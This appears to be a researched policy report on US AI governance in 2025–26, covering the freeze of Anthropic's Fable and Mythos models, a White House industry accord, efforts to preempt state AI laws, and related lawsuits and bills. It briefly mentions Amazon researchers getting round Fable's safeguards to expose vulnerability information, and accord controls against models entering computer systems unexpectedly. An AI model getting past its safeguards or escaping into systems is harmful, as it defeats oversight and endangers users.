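Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable and Mythos. The FT's report, licensed to The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), said the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the company had suspended both for everyone. A person close to Anthropic told the FT that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed information about software vulnerabilities. Yet people close to the matter said Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days earlier.

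As the FT reported, the June order contained no mechanism for stopping a release. But its clause against licensing limits only the section it appears in, not the government's separate powers over exports. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the export controls amounted to licensing anyway. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the FT that export control was "very poorly suited" to the problem because it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence. The controls did not apply to OpenAI's models, which the FT said had shown comparable capabilities.

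An FT editorial of 16 June called the controls "capricious", and its standfirst warned that an opaque policy could hamper AI development. The paper had supported a testing order three weeks earlier, so it was not objecting to government involvement as such. A week after the editorial, the FT published a count of how often Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about risk, regulation or restrictions, which Ars Technica carried as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Such words made up 5 in every 1,000 from Anthropic and its chief executive in 2026, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Sam Altman. This difference does not show that Anthropic's language led to the ban, and the FT had earlier reported a more direct cause, Amazon's discovery.

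By July the government had changed course again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that restricting a model just before release does not slow frontier development, and that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence about risks. It also noted reports that OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, which suggests that "voluntary" cooperation could involve considerable pressure.

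### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. At the launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding.

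The accord deals with how companies supervise themselves rather than with the government's access to models, which is the subject of the June order. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By the same date, the companies are to announce a process for controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reported January dates for board reviews, but the White House said only that companies "will aim" to hold them.

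Outside audits would go beyond existing law, because SB 53 does not require an audit. But the companies hire the auditors themselves under the accord, and missing the December deadline would not in itself break any law.

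## The attempts to stop states regulating AI, 2025 to 2026

The commitments the largest AI companies made to the White House in 2026 are voluntary. Most of the binding American rules written specifically for AI come from the states, and since May 2025 Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to override them. Lawyers call this preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Congress usually replaces state rules with a federal one, but the first attempt to preempt state AI laws offered no replacement.

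### The moratorium in the budget bill

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". It included a moratorium that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws, including existing ones, that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision-making. The moratorium exempted laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could still have applied its fraud law to a scam run with a chatbot, but it could not have enforced a safety law such as SB 53 against frontier AI developers.

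The Senate needed a different design because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority pass a bill without the other party's votes but allows only provisions that affect the budget. A ban on state laws alone has no obvious budgetary effect. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, therefore proposed that states that kept regulating AI should lose access to federal broadband money from the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme.

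The ban thus became a condition that a state could refuse. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research institute LawAI, Bullock (2025) explains that the final drafts would have affected only states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband money. Bullock also quotes a warning from Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry that small conservative states with large rural populations needed the funds, while California and New York could do without them. The condition would therefore have put less pressure on California and New York, whose laws most worried the industry.

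At the end of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for children's online safety and for artists' rights over their names and likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Even Cruz voted for removal, so the margin doesn't show how many senators opposed the idea.

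### The FT's report on the lobbying

On 18 June, two weeks before the vote, the FT reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban. The fullest account of the article in another outlet is *Big Tech lobbies for a 10-year ban on state-level AI regulations*, published by the Turkish news site Harici. It attributes the claim to unnamed people familiar with the matter and describes the lobbyists as acting on the companies' behalf. None of the four companies would comment to the FT, according to AppleInsider.

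Chip Pickering, a former congressman who heads the technology trade group INCOMPAS, did speak on the record. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* quotes him as telling the FT that the ban was "the right policy at the right time for American leadership" and equally important "in the race against China". INCOMPAS's members include all four companies, as well as smaller data, energy and infrastructure businesses and law firms. In 2024 it set up an AI Competition Center to lobby legislators and regulators, and Meta and Amazon's cloud division joined the center in early 2025.

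The FT also quoted opponents. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, called the proposal "a power grab by tech bro-ligarchs". Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University argued that responsible innovators had no reason to fear laws against irresponsible behaviour.

Republicans were divided over the ban. Tillis told the FT that 50 different legal frameworks would plainly be an impediment, and Steve Daines of Montana disliked restricting the states but saw some wisdom in avoiding a patchwork of state laws. Blackburn, whose state had a law protecting musicians from unauthorised uses of AI, opposed the ban, as did Josh Hawley of Missouri. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the budget bill, then said she would have voted against it if she had known it contained the provision.

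The article contrasted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic to show that the AI industry was split too. Altman had told a Senate hearing that requiring companies to meet transparency and safety criteria before releasing their products would be disastrous, and Amodei had warned against relying on self-regulation. As Harici reports them, both remarks are about regulation in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how the two men viewed a ban on state laws.

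### How the story changed as it travelled

A trade group lobbies for many members, who may not have planned anything together. Some outlets made this clearer than others. Telecom Live's headline, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta comes together*, suggests an alliance, but the article still mentions the lobbyists and the unnamed sources. AppleInsider opens by saying that the companies "are lobbying", then explains that INCOMPAS was lobbying for them.

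CDO Magazine's *Big Tech Giants Unite to Block State-Level AI Regulations* (2025) went further, attributing to the FT the claim that the four companies "have jointly launched a major lobbying effort" and calling them a "tech coalition". Lobbyists can act for four companies that have not agreed on a joint campaign or started one. The article was last updated on 7 July, six days after the Senate vote, but still presents the moratorium as a pending proposal.

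Other changes concerned what the lobbyists wanted and what they had achieved. PONT Data&Privacy's *Big Tech lobbies US for 10-year ban against AI regulation* (2025) turned a ban on state laws into "a blanket ban on regulation", which would cover federal rules as well. AppleInsider credited the lobbying with getting the provision into the House bill, whereas in Harici's version the FT reported only that lobbyists were approaching the Senate after the House had voted. AppleInsider also broadened Altman's objection to pre-release requirements into a claim that any regulation would be disastrous.

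Even the quotations are different in Harici's English text, probably because somebody translated the article into Turkish and back. Tegmark's "bro-ligarchs" became "oligarchs", and Pickering's "race against China" became "competition with China".

Bloomberg's separate reporting supports the FT's more careful wording. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations", including INCOMPAS and the Chamber of Commerce, although Microsoft vice president Fred Humphries publicly warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". The companies' trade groups seem to have led the campaign, and Microsoft openly shared their main argument, but neither account supports the claim of a joint launch.

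### One national rule or fifty state laws

Supporters of preemption argue first that state laws are costly to comply with. AI companies sell the same products across the country, and each new state law may bring its own definitions, paperwork and deadlines. Their best example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which requires reasonable care and extensive documentation from developers and from businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring or lending. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed the law, came to support broad preemption partly to get rid of it. The argument is less convincing for laws on frontier models. Illinois legislators borrowed from the California and New York laws for their 2026 bill, so a company that complied with one would already have done much of the work for the others.

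The Justice Department has argued that a patchwork of state laws is particularly hard on start-ups. This argument, too, applies better to Colorado's law than to SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on how much a given law slows American companies down, and publishing a safety framework takes little time compared with training a frontier model. That argument would also count against a burdensome federal rule, so it is a better argument for light regulation than for national regulation.

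The main argument for state laws is that there is nothing to replace them. The FT reported in June, according to Harici, that Congress had passed no meaningful rules on AI testing or data protection. In a letter quoted by PYMNTS, 140 organisations told House leaders that the moratorium would leave a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". That was an exaggeration, since general laws would still have applied. But those laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened, whereas laws like SB 53 make developers plan for it in advance.

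Consumer and child protection are the most popular reasons for keeping state laws, and supporters of preemption have tried to address them with exceptions. Bullock points out that "child safety" is broad and poorly defined, and that states could present many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety measures. A broad exception would therefore preserve much of the patchwork of state laws, but narrowing it would put some protections at risk.

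In its 2024 editorial on SB 1047, the FT preferred federal rules to state ones and called for Congress to legislate. That does not imply support for a decade without federal or state rules. In the same month as the lobbying report, Lex defended safety laws and cited a New York bill that the moratorium would have made unenforceable.

### The December order

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the administration's AI Action Plan again tied federal funding to state AI rules. The plan told agencies with AI-related discretionary funds to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding money, and to limit funding where the state's rules might make that funding less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work.

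Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported in August that OpenAI, Meta and Google were still lobbying the White House and Congress. In November Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but it failed within weeks. A draft executive order leaked the same month and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), was then delayed amid opposition in Congress, including from Republicans.

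Trump signed the order, number 14365, on 11 December 2025. It tells agencies to look for ways to defeat or discourage state AI laws, but it does not cancel them. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives the president a general power to do that. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. Several headlines gave the wrong impression of the order's effect. Semafor's *Trump signs executive order banning states from regulating AI* (2025) correctly says in its text that the order "cannot override state laws".

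| Part of the order | What it directs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | The Justice Department challenges state AI laws that it considers unlawful | It has to persuade a court |
| List of "onerous" laws | The Commerce Department evaluates state laws and publishes the worst | The list has no legal force of its own |
| Funding | Commerce withholds some broadband money; other agencies review their discretionary grants | Congress may not have authorised such conditions |
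| Disclosure standard | The FCC considers a federal reporting rule that would override state ones | The FCC regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service |
| Deception policy | The Federal Trade Commission argues that some state laws force AI systems to mislead consumers | A policy statement generally cannot preempt a law |
| Legislative proposal | White House advisers draft a preemption law | Congress has to pass it |

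At the signing, Trump said that developers needed "a central source of approval" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*), but the order does not create one.

California had the most to lose, because it has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The leaked draft had criticised both SB 53 and Colorado's law, but the signed order names only Colorado's. Bullock thought this made a challenge to SB 53 less certain but still probable.

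One of the task force's suggested arguments is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct it even where Congress has passed no law. In 2023, the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* that a state law generally does not break this rule unless it deliberately favours local businesses over out-of-state ones. Most of the disputed AI laws treat local and out-of-state businesses alike.

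Supporters of the argument prefer a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, about an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone alike can still be struck down if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To strike down a safety law on that basis, a judge would have to decide that it did little for safety. Bullock regards that as a policy judgment that courts are unlikely to take away from a legislature. A law that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones would be much easier to challenge.

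The threat to funding may matter more, because it could influence legislators without a court ruling. The order targets BEAD money, more than $21 billion by Bullock's estimate, that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Unlike the last version of the moratorium, the order threatens this money even if a state has accepted no new funds.

States could argue that Congress set a formula for distributing the money and did not let the administration add conditions about AI. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled on similar grounds against the Transportation Department, which had required grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. But the BEAD statute exempts the programme's decisions from some of the usual procedural rules, and in lawsuits brought under the statute, courts can overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct.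 Bullock concludes that nobody knows who would win, and that the prospect of waiting years for the money might be enough to deter some states.

### Courts and states in 2026

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and on 24 April it moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. It also noted that the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws had been due on 11 March.

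The department objected in particular to an exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains the department's argument that the exemption authorises different treatment of protected groups without the justification the Constitution requires. Winning on that point would not help the government much against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination.

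The case soon slowed down. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, and xAI would file that request only after the state finished writing its rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. This gave xAI temporary relief without a ruling on whether the law was constitutional.

*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in June 2026, said the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state AI law or withholding money. The claim about going to court overlooks the Colorado case, unless it refers only to lawsuits the government starts itself.

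xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company argued that it violated free speech, but on 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether the free speech argument was likely to succeed, so the ruling says little about whether such laws are constitutional. The suit was private, with no federal involvement.

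State legislatures continued to regulate AI, introducing 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacting 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by Niparko (2026) in *AI Regulation in 2026*. The bills covered many subjects, and most would not have affected frontier developers. The Associated Press found that lawmakers were turning from broad laws to narrower ones, such as those on chatbots and children, and attributed the change to earlier vetoes by governors who had found broad bills too onerous.

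Illinois went further than California in one respect, with a bill that would require large developers to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, so Republican legislators had backed the kind of law that Trump wanted to discourage. In June it was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature. Asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said that Illinois was "pretty independent".

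### What Congress offered instead

The administration published a national policy framework in 2026 that urged Congress to preempt state laws and to legislate on child protection, intellectual property and free speech. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

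That phrase is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium and would probably leave states free to regulate many uses of AI, such as hiring. SB 53 would be at greater risk of preemption. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and the Associated Press reported "withering criticism" from leading members of both parties.

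In September Cruz was negotiating a stronger bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state laws and require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Neither the Biden order nor SB 53 gave officials that power. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Even so, Cruz's position had changed considerably since the summer of 2025, when he was asking states to give up their AI laws without any federal safety rules in return.

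News From The States reported in late September, in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), that Congress was unlikely to pass anything substantial on AI before the November midterm elections. The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. In December, Smith predicted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the patchwork of state laws would survive the change but that the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.
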